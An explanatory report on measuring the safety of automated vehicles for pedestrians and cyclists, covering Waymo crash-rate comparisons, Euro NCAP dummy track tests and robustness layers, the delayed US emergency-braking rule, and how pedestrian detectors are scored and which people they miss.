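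Waymo adjusts for underreporting by raising the crash count for human drivers. If police record only 68 percent of injury crashes, the true total is about 1.47 times the recorded one. But this correction is a national average for all injury crashes, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may vary from place to place. It may also differ for pedestrians and cyclists. A cyclist with a bruised knee and a scratched bicycle may ride home without reporting the crash, while a driver with a dented car has an insurance claim to make.

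Without the correction, the expected numbers would fall to about 63 pedestrian crashes and 44 cyclist crashes, but Waymo's reductions would still be 89 and 80 percent, respectively.

Teoh and colleagues adjusted the count of automated-vehicle crashes. They read the companies' crash descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known company's name on it. A complaint of pain did not usually count as a reason to call if the person then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. They removed 78 percent of the 736 crashes they examined across all companies, including 33 of the 39 in which a vehicle touched a pedestrian.

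This avoids guessing how many crashes human drivers don't report, but it relies on the team's judgement, and the companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the crash descriptions. Police were involved in 16 percent of the crashes that the team considered too minor to report. Only one pedestrian crash remained for Waymo's driverless cars, so including one more would have doubled the rate.

Both studies also leave out some crashes that involve no contact, such as when a cyclist swerves to avoid a car and falls without touching it. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, so the omission may not favour either automated vehicles or human drivers, but both studies understate the harm to cyclists.

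### How many people did the car meet?

The number of crashes per mile depends on both how often a vehicle encounters pedestrians and cyclists and how well it handles each encounter. Suppose two fleets each hit one in every million pedestrians they encounter. If one fleet drives downtown and encounters ten times as many pedestrians per mile as the other, it will have ten times the crash rate, even though both are equally good at avoiding pedestrians.

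Crashes per encounter with a pedestrian or cyclist would be a better measure than crashes per mile, but nobody has counted how often human drivers have these encounters. Jackson and colleagues note that the United States lacks good national data even on how far people walk. AV sensors could count encounters for their own fleet, which would help engineers compare software versions, but there would still be no human rate to compare with.

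Waymo's weighting by location is a partial substitute, because places with many crashes tend to have many people. It cannot account for the time of day, because the traffic data Waymo uses are annual averages. This is a serious gap for pedestrians, since most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 percent of Waymo's driverless crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. This could mean that Waymo's cars do worse at night, or that people take more taxis at night. People outside the company would need its mileage by time of day to tell which.

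### Changing rules and changing software

The definition of a reportable crash has also changed. California has required companies to report crashes with any damage since 2014. NHTSA's nationwide order, in force since 2021, at first covered any physical contact, and Teoh and colleagues found a report of a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Since June 16, 2025, the order has set minimum levels of property damage closer to those for police reports. A chart of all reported crashes could therefore show a fall in 2025 even if driving had not improved. Counts of injury crashes should be less affected, because companies have had to report those throughout.

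The reports also need a lot of cleaning. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records but found only 977 separate incidents, because companies had filed updates and two firms sometimes had to report the same crash.

A harder problem is that the vehicle changes. Waymo combines miles from every version of its software and hardware. It replies to critics that research on other safety technology does the same, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. All of this is true, but the published rate is still an average of past versions rather than the rate for the version now on the road.

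Waymo's cars drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At their average rate, they would have about 1.3 pedestrian injury crashes over that distance. If a faulty update doubled the risk to pedestrians, they would have about 2.6. Three crashes in a quarter would not be unusual in either case, so it would take a long time to detect the fault from crash counts.

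Waymo cites the consistency of its results as a strength. Its reduction in pedestrian injury crashes was 93 percent at the end of both March and June 2026. However, about four fifths of the miles in the June figure were already in the March figure, so the percentage could hardly have changed much. Results from separate cities are better evidence. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes, says their consistency helps support the conclusions. The reduction in injury crashes of all kinds ranges from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco.

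A software update also doesn't always fix the fault it was written for. In November 2026, federal regulators were investigating whether Waymo had fixed the software that let its cars illegally pass stopped school buses, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Reports of such passes had continued after the update. These passes are dangerous because children may be crossing in front of the bus, but a pass adds nothing to the injury count if no child is there.

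### Other companies and other cities

Waymo is the only company whose crash rate outsiders can calculate. US companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) states that without mileage it is impossible to know how common crashes are for other companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes worth reporting to the police among Cruise's driverless cars, two of them with pedestrians, but could not calculate a crash rate from them. Waymo publishes only its miles without a human driver, but its supervised miles would be hard to use anyway because safety drivers prevent some crashes.

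It is risky to treat Waymo's record as evidence about automated vehicles in general, because companies use different sensors, software and standards for deciding when a vehicle is ready. A company with poor results also has little reason to volunteer its mileage, so the public figures may well come from one of the safer fleets.

A good record may not carry over to a new city either. Waymo's comparison covers non-freeway driving in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, none of which gets much snow. Snow can hide lane markings and kerbs, and people in heavy coats and hoods look and move differently. Local habits of walking and cycling also differ. For Austin, Teoh and colleagues had only two crashes in 0.56 million miles. That put Waymo's rate 3 percent above that of human drivers, but two crashes are too few to show much about how it would do there. Waymo now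 has 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes. In a new city, the cars therefore drive among people for some time before there are enough local crash data to judge them.

Better reporting would shorten that period. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month for each location, with supervised and driverless miles kept apart. They also propose these changes to the federal crash database:

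- a marker for the most complete record of each crash, so that researchers don't count it twice
- limits on how much of a crash description a company may black out
- standard codes for the type of crash, the damage and the severity of injuries, matching those in police data
- a record of whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control just before the impact

With these changes, a researcher could calculate crash rates directly instead of reading hundreds of descriptions. Waymo already publishes much of this information for its own fleet, including downloadable lists of crashes and miles by area, so the changes would matter most for companies that now publish nothing. Researchers would still not know how many pedestrians and cyclists each vehicle met. Deaths would also still be rare, so there would still be too little evidence about them.

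### Can near misses take the place of crashes?

There are many near misses for every collision. If near misses reliably predicted crashes, testers could learn from them in far fewer miles and without waiting for someone to get hurt. A near miss is commonly defined as an encounter with a post-encroachment time (PET) below some limit, such as 1.5 seconds.

Evidence from human driving gives this idea some support. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used data from 100 cars fitted with cameras and sensors and followed for about a year. The drivers had 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Drivers with more near-crashes tended to have more crashes, and both had similar causes. But estimates that included near-crashes tended to understate how much factors such as distraction raise the risk of a crash. Most of the events involved other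 vehicles, so the study is weaker evidence about pedestrians and cyclists.

Another method is to estimate the number of crashes from the pattern of close encounters. Observers record the PET of each encounter at a junction and fit a statistical curve to the smallest values. They then extend the curve to zero, where both road users would be in the same place at the same time. *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) applied this method to vehicles crossing each other's paths at junctions with traffic lights and found a promising match with the junctions' crash records. The weakness is that the estimate depends on the shape of the curve beyond the closest encounter observed.

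Both methods assume that near misses turn into crashes in much the same way throughout the data. That assumption may not hold for automated vehicles. One that reacts faster than a person may pass at a PET of 1.2 seconds with little risk, so counting close passes would make it look more dangerous than it is. A vehicle that usually leaves generous gaps but occasionally fails to recognise someone would look safer than it is, because its rare failures would not show up as a growing number of near misses.

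PET can also understate the danger when the cyclist avoids the collision. If a cyclist brakes hard because an AV has pulled out, the PET may be quite large, because braking delays the cyclist's arrival at the point where their paths cross. Measuring sudden braking or swerving by the cyclist would catch this. The vehicle's own log is not enough, because it won't include near misses with cyclists the software didn't detect. Cameras can record these near misses, but only at junctions that have them.

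## How does a test track stand in for a person?

On a closed track, a soft dummy on a moving platform takes the place of the person, so a crew can stage a near miss as often as it likes, and a run can end in a collision without hurting anyone. But the crew has to supply everything a street would normally provide, including the parked cars and the timing that puts the dummy in the vehicle's path.

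### What the track needs

The crew has to know precisely where the car and the dummy are. Satellite positioning with a correction signal can locate both to within a few centimetres. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the rulebook for part of the European safety rating, requires positions accurate to 3 cm, speeds accurate to 0.1 km/h and at least 100 readings a second.

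In tests of automatic emergency braking (AEB), a robot usually works the steering wheel and the accelerator. It has to keep the car within 5 cm of its planned path and no more than 1 km/h above the chosen speed, which few human drivers could do repeatedly.

An AV needs no robot to drive it, but the encounter is harder to stage because the AV chooses its own speed. A robot holds the car at 40 km/h until the emergency braking cuts in, so the crew knows when it will arrive. An AV may slow down beside a row of parked vehicles, and a dummy on a fixed schedule would then cross well ahead of it. The crew could count that as a success for careful driving. They could also make the dummy wait for the AV, which tests the emergency response but gives the AV less credit for its caution. A thorough programme would run the test both ways.

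Some dummies ride on a belt, which can only pull them in a straight line. Others stand on a self-propelled platform. In 2018, Automotive Testing Technology International described one from the equipment maker AB Dynamics that is 65 mm high, carries a pedestrian or cyclist dummy at up to 50 km/h and can follow a curved path. Its shallow sloping sides reflect little radar, which helps keep the car's sensors from reacting to the platform instead of the dummy. The slopes also let the car roll over the platform after a hit.

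Test sites differ in how much of a street they provide. AstaZero, near Borås in Sweden, has a mock town centre where a dummy can emerge from behind a building front, a rural road, and a large open area for high-speed tests. Mcity, which the University of Michigan opened in Ann Arbor in 2015, fits a small network of city streets into 32 acres (13 hectares), with marked crossings, cycle lanes, traffic lights and a roundabout. Replica streets are useful for AVs, which need lanes and signals to drive normally, but most Euro NCAP tests with pedestrians and cyclists need little more than a wide, empty stretch of asphalt.

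Equipment for testing with cyclists took time to develop. *Final report, A-TEAM phase 2b*, from an earlier AstaZero project funded by Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, reports that suitable test methods did not yet exist and that much of the equipment was technically immature.

### A child runs out from behind parked cars

One of Euro NCAP's hardest pedestrian tests imitates a child running into the road from between parked cars.

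1. The crew parks two dark cars along the test car's path. The test car passes a small SUV first and then a lower family car, and the child dummy emerges just beyond them.
2. The crew sets the test car's speed, from 10 to 60 km/h in steps of 10. The dummy always moves at 5 km/h, which is a modest pace for a running child.
3. The crew chooses the impact point, which is where the dummy would meet the car's front if the car never braked. It lies 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way across the car's width, measured from the side the child comes from.
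4. The car approaches, and the platform starts when the car reaches a calculated distance.
5. The run counts only if both stay within their tolerances until the car reacts. The dummy may be at most 0.2 km/h too fast or too slow and 5 cm off its line.
6. The run ends when the car stops, the dummy leaves its path or the two touch. Software draws a virtual box around the dummy and records the car's speed when its outline reaches the box.

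The calculated distance in step 4 depends on how long the dummy needs. Suppose it starts 4 m from the impact point and moves at a steady 5 km/h, or 1.39 m/s:

time = 4 m ÷ 1.39 m/s ≈ 2.9 s

A dummy moving at 5 km/h covers 4 metres in 2.9 seconds. A car at 40 km/h travels 32 m in that time, so it must be 32 m from the point where their paths cross when the dummy starts. If the platform carrying the dummy needs the first metre to get up to speed, the crossing takes 3.6 seconds and the car must be 40 m away.

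A timing error of 0.1 seconds moves the impact point by 14 cm. On a car 1.8 m wide, a hit planned for 50 percent of the width would land at 42 or 58 percent. Permitted speed errors can cause similar shifts. A dummy moving at 5.2 km/h goes 16 cm too far in the time it should take to cover 4 m, and a car at 41 km/h arrives early enough to move the impact point by 10 cm. The platform and the car therefore share their positions by radio during the run.

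The impact point matters because it determines how long the car has to react. Suppose the parked cars stand 1 m from the side of the test car as it passes. A child who would be hit at the 25 percent point is in the open for only 1.45 m, or about 1.0 seconds. At the 75 percent point, it is 2.35 m and 1.7 seconds. With braking at 7 m/s², the car can stop in time only if the brakes take full effect within these times of the child coming into the open:

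| Impact point | Car at 40 km/h | Car at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.25 s | Cannot stop in time |
| 50 percent | 0.57 s | 0.18 s |
| 75 percent | 0.90 s | 0.50 s |

A car that scores badly at the 25 percent point may therefore have good sensors but too little time. An AV could instead pass the parked cars at 30 km/h, which would give it 0.45 seconds at the 25 percent point, more than it gets at 40 km/h.

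### How the run becomes a score

Six speeds, three impact points and two light conditions give 36 combinations. The carmaker predicts a colour-coded result for each one before testing starts. A run without a collision is green and earns full credit. In a run at 60 km/h, an impact at up to 10 km/h is yellow and earns 0.75, up to 20 km/h is orange and earns 0.5, up to 30 km/h is brown and earns 0.25, and anything faster is red and earns nothing.

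Euro NCAP then excludes the combinations the carmaker predicted as red and randomly picks five for daylight and five for night, which a laboratory tests. It allows a 2 km/h difference from the prediction because results vary somewhat between laboratories. If a run goes worse than predicted, the carmaker can pay for two more and has to pass both. For the main combinations, passing two checks out of three earns 67 percent of the predicted score. If the carmaker gave no evidence for its predictions, passing only one of the three earns nothing.

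The partial credit is sensible because the risk of injury rises steeply with impact speed. But a car can earn a respectable score while still hitting the child in many of the runs. The whole scenario is worth 2.5 of the 100 points for crash avoidance.

Euro NCAP applies the same method to nine other encounters with pedestrians and cyclists.

| Encounter | Dummy's speed (km/h) | Car's speed (km/h) | Standard night runs |
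|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walks out from the near side | 5 | 10 to 60 | Yes |
| Adult runs out from the far side | 8 | 10 to 60 | Yes |
| Child emerges from behind parked cars | 5 | 10 to 60 | Yes |
| Adult walks along the road ahead | 5 | 10 to 80 | Yes |
| Adult crosses as the car turns | 5 | 10 to 25 | No |
| Cyclist crosses from the near side | 15 | 10 to 60 | No |
| Cyclist crosses from the far side | 20 | 10 to 60 | No |
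| Cyclist emerges from behind parked cars | 10 | 10 to 60 | No |
| Cyclist rides along the road ahead | 15 or 20 | 20 to 80 | No |
| Cyclist crosses as the car turns | 15 | 10 to 25 | No |

The last column shows a gap in the tests for cyclists in the dark. Euro NCAP relies mainly on evidence from the carmaker for these cases, although it can ask for a track test.

### How a dummy passes for a person

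Cameras, lidar and radar each respond to different properties, and a dummy has to reproduce all of them. For cameras, it needs a human outline and ordinary clothes. For lidar, its surfaces must reflect infrared light about as strongly as cloth and skin do. For radar, it must return an echo about as strong as a person's. The human body is mostly water and reflects radar well, but the foam that makes a dummy safe to hit is nearly transparent to radar, so makers add reflective material to the foam or the clothing.

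Radar also detects movement within the body. It measures speed from the change in the echo's frequency, known as the Doppler effect. When someone walks, the trunk moves fairly steadily, while each leg swings forward faster than the trunk and then stops on the ground. The echo therefore contains a range of speeds that changes with every step. A rigid figure sliding on a platform would produce a single speed, so Euro NCAP's pedestrian dummies have moving legs.

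Bicycle wheels produce a similar effect. The top of a rolling wheel moves forward at twice the bicycle's speed, while the part touching the ground is momentarily still. *Soft Bicycle 360 approved by Euro NCAP* (Awan, 2026) describes an AB Dynamics cyclist dummy whose wheels touch the road and so turn at the right speed. The rider is made of foam and the spokes are nylon string. The company says it chose the materials to give a realistic radar echo.

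The international standard for these dummies is ISO 19206. Part 2 covers adult and child pedestrians, and Part 4 covers cyclists. With a common standard, a car should get much the same result in two laboratories that use dummies from different makers, but every laboratory also ends up testing with nearly the same few dummy designs.

Euro NCAP's tests use dummies of one adult pedestrian, one child and one adult cyclist. None represents someone using a wheelchair, pushing a pram or pushing a bicycle, as the woman killed in Tempe was. The dummies also don't look at the car or wave it on. An AV that predicts crossings partly from where people are looking gets no useful gaze information from a dummy, so track tests could make its predictions look worse than they are. But a dummy never hesitates or turns back, so the tests leave out behaviour that may be harder to handle.

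### Tests that carmakers can prepare for

Another weakness of published tests is that carmakers can tune their systems to pass them. Palao, Schram and colleagues explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that a system optimised for a few known tests can score highly and then do much worse after a small, realistic change to the test. Two of the researchers work for Euro NCAP, so they are partly criticising their own organisation's earlier tests.

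The track also makes the task easier. Euro NCAP requires dry asphalt, good visibility and a plain background. During most runs, the crew must keep objects that aren't part of the scenario at least 5 m from the car's path. In daylight, strong shadows are not allowed, and the car must not drive towards a low sun.

A Swedish project called VERDAS compared these conditions with the places where drivers hit pedestrians. AstaZero led the project, and its partners included Volvo, Toyota's European arm and two insurers. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues report the results in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*. In 52 percent of German pedestrian crashes and 53 percent of Swedish ones, the car was going straight and the pedestrian was crossing its path. These crashes accounted for 63 to 71 percent of pedestrian deaths, depending on the database, so Euro NCAP was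 right to concentrate on crossings.

Next, the team examined 140 crossing crashes in detail, using photographs, maps, insurance files and, for 33 of them, images from the car's camera. In 124 cases, nearby objects could complicate detection, and in 99, several posts stood on the side the pedestrian came from. Something blocked the view of the pedestrian in 67 cases, most often a parked, stopped or moving vehicle. Only a few crash sites were as free of surrounding objects as a test track.

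These counts show that a test without posts leaves out something cars nearly always have to deal with. They don't show that posts delay braking, because posts line most city streets, including those where nobody gets hit, and the team did not choose the 140 cases at random.

The project also had data on how people move. In 471 reconstructed German crashes, the pedestrians were moving at about 7 km/h on average, with a standard deviation of more than 4 km/h, so the test speeds of 5 and 8 km/h cover only part of the range. Sensors at a crossing in Norway recorded many pedestrians crossing at an angle, sometimes from well outside the painted lines. At a crossing in Stockholm, people tended to speed up just before stepping into the road. A belt-driven dummy that reaches a steady speed early and crosses at a right angle reproduces neither behaviour. Two crossings are too few to show how common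 these behaviours are elsewhere.

Petersson and colleagues proposed adding one realistic object at a time to the existing tests, such as a row of four bollards or a signpost 7 cm thick in front of the dummy's path. This would keep the test repeatable and show which object caused a problem. A follow-up project that ended in October 2026 developed similar tests for cyclists, according to Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance 2 (VERDAS 2)*.

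### What Euro NCAP changed in 2026

Euro NCAP's new rules widen the tests in two ways. They cover more speeds and impact points, from which Euro NCAP picks at random, so a carmaker can no longer prepare for a handful of runs. They also add "robustness layers", which are small changes to a standard test. In the test with the hidden child, the laboratory can make these changes:

- The dummy moves 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower.
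- It starts a quarter of the distance closer to the impact point.
- It crosses at an angle of up to 20 degrees from its usual path.
- A person takes over the steering and accelerator 4 seconds before the impact and drives in a relaxed way, perhaps looking at a phone so as not to react to the dummy.

Raising the child's speed to 8 km/h leaves the car much less time to respond. In the example with the parked cars 1 m away, a child who would be hit at the 50 percent point is then in the open for less than 0.9 seconds. A car at 40 km/h would have about 0.06 seconds to get its brakes fully working, instead of 0.57 seconds at the child's original speed. Euro NCAP accepts any result better than red for this change.

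Other layers concern what the sensors detect, such as different clothing, rain, glare or clutter. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives laboratories exact layouts for clutter and blocked views, and VERDAS contributed to these layouts. But Euro NCAP does not routinely run these layers on the track. It relies mainly on the carmaker's data from real driving, which is weaker evidence because the carmaker selects and analyses it.

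The incentive is also small, since the layers make up about 10 percent of the score for frontal collisions. In the hidden-child test, ten layers share 0.25 points, so each is worth 0.025 points out of 100. A carmaker that cared only about its rating could ignore several of them. The wider range of speeds and impact points probably matters more, because most of the score depends on it.

### How well current systems do

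In Euro NCAP's research for the new rules, Palao and colleagues report that most emergency braking systems performed consistently across different speeds and impact points until the time to react became short. Performance fell in tests such as the hidden child at the 25 percent impact point. Changes to the dummy's speed, direction or starting position generally reduced performance more than changes to the scene did.

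Some cars also had trouble with changes a human driver would hardly notice. Some systems that did well in the standard test braked much more weakly when there were traffic cones beside the path, or when a car was parked on the near side while a cyclist crossed from the far side. The published overview covers only four cars and groups the results into broad bands, so it shows that such failures occur but not how common they are.

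Cyclists also get hit by opening car doors, whether a driver or a robotaxi passenger opens them. Euro NCAP's 2026 tests check whether the car warns the person inside or keeps the door locked when a cyclist approaches from behind. Palao and colleagues found that a parked vehicle nearby could partly block the rear radar that detects the cyclist.

In 2024, IIHS president David Harkey said the institute's research had shown that existing systems for pedestrians weren't performing well in the dark (Carrier Management, 2024). NHTSA's November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports that preliminary tests of 2025 models also found difficulties in consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, but it gives no failure rates.

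Darkness is a bigger problem at high speed. At 45 mph (72 km/h), a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 39 m to stop, so it has to recognise a person in dark clothes from at least that far away, with only its headlights to provide light for the camera. An AV with lidar has an advantage because lidar supplies its own light.

### The US rule on pedestrian braking

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but the United States has adopted a legal minimum, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) sets out its history. NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024 and gave most carmakers until September 1, 2029 to comply. New cars and light trucks will have to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them automatically at speeds up to 45 mph. NHTSA estimated that the whole rule, which also covers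 collisions with other vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year.

The American standard, FMVSS 127, is stricter than the European rating, Euro NCAP, in one respect. It requires the car to avoid the pedestrian dummy altogether in its tests, while Euro NCAP gives partial credit for a slower impact. NHTSA had to correct an error in the American test procedure for the scenario with a hidden pedestrian, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

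Carmakers' main trade group argued that the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety, and in January 2025 the group asked a federal court to review it. The case has been on hold since February 2025.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the 2029 deadline to September 1, 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. Although NHTSA wrote in its press release that the department "extends" the mandate, the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the proposal, which is open to public comment for 60 days after publication.

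NHTSA argues that the technology has improved less than expected and that carmakers need time to make it reliable. It is also asking for data on false alarms and the risks of unexpected braking, which are legitimate concerns. But the delay does harm if carmakers could meet the standard sooner. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. The group found it especially confusing because the government is also speeding up the deployment of AVs, which rely on automatic braking.

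According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), carmakers have now fitted some form of AEB to almost every new American vehicle weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), as they had promised. But buyers still can't easily tell how well it works for pedestrians. NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking to its safety ratings for 2026 models, but Shepardson (2025) reported that the agency had delayed this until the 2027 model year.

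## How is the ability to see people tested?

Track tests use a handful of dummies against a plain background, so testers also run the detector (the software that picks objects out of sensor data) on recordings from ordinary streets to see how well it detects real people. One collection can contain more than 100,000 pedestrians, and testers can easily reuse it for each new version of the software. This is called open-loop testing because the detector's output doesn't affect the next image. It can show that the detector missed a man at the kerb, but not whether the car would have hit him.

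### Scoring a detector

Human annotators first draw a box around every pedestrian and cyclist in the recording. The box is a rectangle in a camera image and a three-dimensional block in lidar data. The detector then draws its own boxes and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. Testers discard the boxes that score below a chosen threshold and compare the rest with the annotators' boxes.

The detector's box rarely coincides exactly with the annotator's, so testers need a rule for what counts as a match. They divide the area that the boxes share by the total area that the two cover, and for pedestrians in camera images they usually require a result of at least 0.5. Suppose the annotator's box is 50 pixels wide and 120 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 15 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 4,200 pixels and cover 7,800 in total, which gives 0.54, so the pedestrian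 counts as found. If the error is 20 pixels, the result is 0.43, so the pedestrian counts as missed and the detector's box counts as a false alarm.

From these counts testers calculate the standard measures, which Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, set out as follows:

recall = people found / (people found + people missed)

precision = people found / (people found + false alarms)

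The miss rate is 1 minus recall. If a recording contains 200 pedestrians and the detector draws 190 boxes, 160 of them correct, its recall is 80 percent (160 of 200), its miss rate is 20 percent and its precision is 84 percent (160 of 190). The other 30 boxes are false alarms, each of which could make a car brake when no one is there.

A miss rate is hard to interpret without the confidence threshold used to measure it. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of YOLOv12, a fast general-purpose camera detector. It missed 6 percent of pedestrians when they counted every detection, 20 percent when they required a confidence of at least 0.25, and 62 percent at 0.75. A lower threshold finds more people but produces more false alarms. Benchmarks therefore rank detectors by average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall.

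### Which misses matter

An average score gives equal weight to everyone in the picture. If a street has 20 pedestrians and one of them is crossing just ahead of the car, a detector that misses only her has a recall of 95 percent. A detector that finds her but misses three people on a distant pavement is safer, even though its recall is only 85 percent.

One remedy is to count only the misses that could cause a crash. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of misses within 20 m of the car. The right distance depends on speed, since 20 m is enough for a car to stop from 30 km/h but not from 50 km/h.

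Time to collision (TTC) takes speed into account. Gamerdinger and colleagues give each object a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(3·(TTC − 2.5)))

An object's weight is 0.99 at one second from a collision, 0.82 at two seconds, 0.18 at three and 0.01 at four. Pedestrians can change direction instantly, so anyone within about four seconds' walk of the car, or 5 to 6 m, gets the full weight whichever way they are heading. The researchers multiply the weight by the severity of the likely injury and count the worst miss 16 times as much as an ordinary one. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes another scoring method, which also includes the time the detector takes to find an object.

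The steep drop in weight between two and three seconds is debatable. A low weight is reasonable for a single miss, because a car at 50 km/h that fails to detect someone 42 m away still has time to stop. But if the detector keeps missing that person for another second, the car has no spare distance in which to stop.

However, the overlap rule may be stricter than safety requires. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) tested a simulated car that received pedestrian positions with random errors, whose standard deviation was up to 12 percent of the distance and 1.5 degrees of direction. The errors hardly changed how close the car came to the pedestrian. In one scenario, with a pedestrian standing in the road, the driving software failed even when the positions were perfect, so no detection score would have revealed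 the fault.

### Three misses in a row

A car doesn't depend on any single image. If a detector misses a person in 20 percent of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing them in three given frames in a row is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent

At ten frames a second, three misses in a row last 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 m. Such a run could start at many points in a three-second approach, so the chance of at least one is about 17 percent. Longer runs are much rarer. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case in which the software loses track of a stopped car only after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent, the software would miss all of nine given consecutive frames about once in two million times.

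But misses are often not independent, because whatever caused the first one, such as a dark coat on an unlit street or a parked van hiding a child, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Salay and colleagues treat errors in locating an oncoming car as independent from frame to frame when rain causes them, whereas an awkwardly reflective surface causes the same error every time.

Suppose one pedestrian in eight is in dark clothes on an unlit street, and the detector misses these people in 90 percent of frames and everyone else in 10 percent. The overall miss rate is 20 percent. The chance of three misses in a row is 9.2 percent, compared with 0.8 percent if the detector missed everyone at the same 20 percent rate. The chance of nine in a row is 4.8 percent, and almost all of these long runs involve the people in dark clothes.

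Piazzoni and colleagues tested the effect of such gaps by randomly dropping detections of a vehicle ahead. The simulated car avoided more collisions as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75 percent, but a higher share brought no further gain. The length of the longest gap had a much larger effect. Even with a low share of detections, the car could avoid a collision if every gap was short.

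Short gaps in detection were more harmful when a pedestrian was crossing. The researchers repeatedly erased the software's record of having detected the pedestrian, so that it could not work out a speed. As the chance of erasure approached 50 percent per frame, the software stopped predicting the crossing and the car did not brake, much as in Tempe. For each person in a recording, testers should therefore report the longest run of frames without a detection and the distance at which steady tracking began, as well as the share of frames with a detection.

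### What the recordings contain

Researchers mostly use a few public datasets, so the gaps in these datasets limit what anyone outside a company can test.

| Dataset | Sensors | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Cameras and lidar | Front view only |
| nuScenes | Six cameras and lidar | 1,000 urban scenes, all-round view |
| Waymo Open Dataset | Five cameras and five lidars | Recorded by Waymo's vehicles |
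| CityPersons | Camera | German cities by day |
| EuroCity Persons | Camera | European cities by day and night |
| BDD100K | Camera | US cities by day and night |

For *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled the ages of 20,115 clearly visible pedestrians from the three camera datasets. Only 591 were children, and the night part of EuroCity Persons had just 68 children. The researchers also found too few images with fog or snow to analyse. People normally drive carefully when recording these datasets, so hardly anyone in them is about to be hit.

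According to *PMMA* (2026), the widely used driving datasets don't distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from those without, so nobody can use the labels to calculate a separate miss rate for wheelchair users. An older collection of more than 17,000 images labels wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, but all the images come from indoor places such as hospitals, according to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025). *PMMA* introduces an outdoor collection of people using wheelchairs, walkers and canes. There is good reason to suspect a higher miss rate for wheelchair users, because they are lower than standing adults and have no walking legs for a detector to recognise, but this is only an inference.

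### Who gets missed

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that detectors do worse on children than on adults. The best-known figures come from Li and colleagues, who ran eight camera detectors on the labelled pedestrians described above. On average, the detectors missed 43.9 percent of children and 23.8 percent of adults. The relative gap was widest for the two most accurate detectors, which missed only about 5 percent of adults but 26 percent of children. Part of the reason is probably that a child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and smaller objects are harder to detect.

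The detectors' average miss rate for adults rose from 19 percent by day to 38 percent at night. For children it rose from 41 to 63 percent, although the night figure is based on very few children. The detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night they missed 37 percent of women and 33 percent of men.

The study also attracted attention for a result on skin tone that has since changed. In the first version, detection was just over 7.5 percentage points better for light-skinned people, according to the King's College London press release *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. In the revised version, published in a journal in 2025, the average miss rates are 30.2 percent for light-skinned and 29.7 percent for dark-skinned pedestrians, and the difference is not statistically significant. Three of the eight detectors had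 a significant gap, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. All the skin-tone data come from one American dataset, so the results may not apply to every detector or city.

These detectors are now old. Khoshkdahan and colleagues included newer ones, the YOLOv12 models, in a test of eight detectors on about 195,000 European pedestrians. They asked how a person's pose and the view of their body affect detection. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average differences were:

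| Pedestrian | Compared with | Extra misses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
| Legs together | Legs apart or bent | 6.8 |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden | The same joint visible | 21.1 |
| A wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden | The same joint visible | 12.2 |

The cases that detectors missed more often are common in traffic. A driver sees most crossing pedestrians from the side, people waiting at the kerb tend to have their legs together, and a parked car hides the lower body first. The differences for pose remained when the researchers left out pedestrians who were small in the image, so distance does not explain them. But detectors varied widely. The best one, built specifically for pedestrians, missed under 6 percent of them at this threshold and showed much smaller differences.

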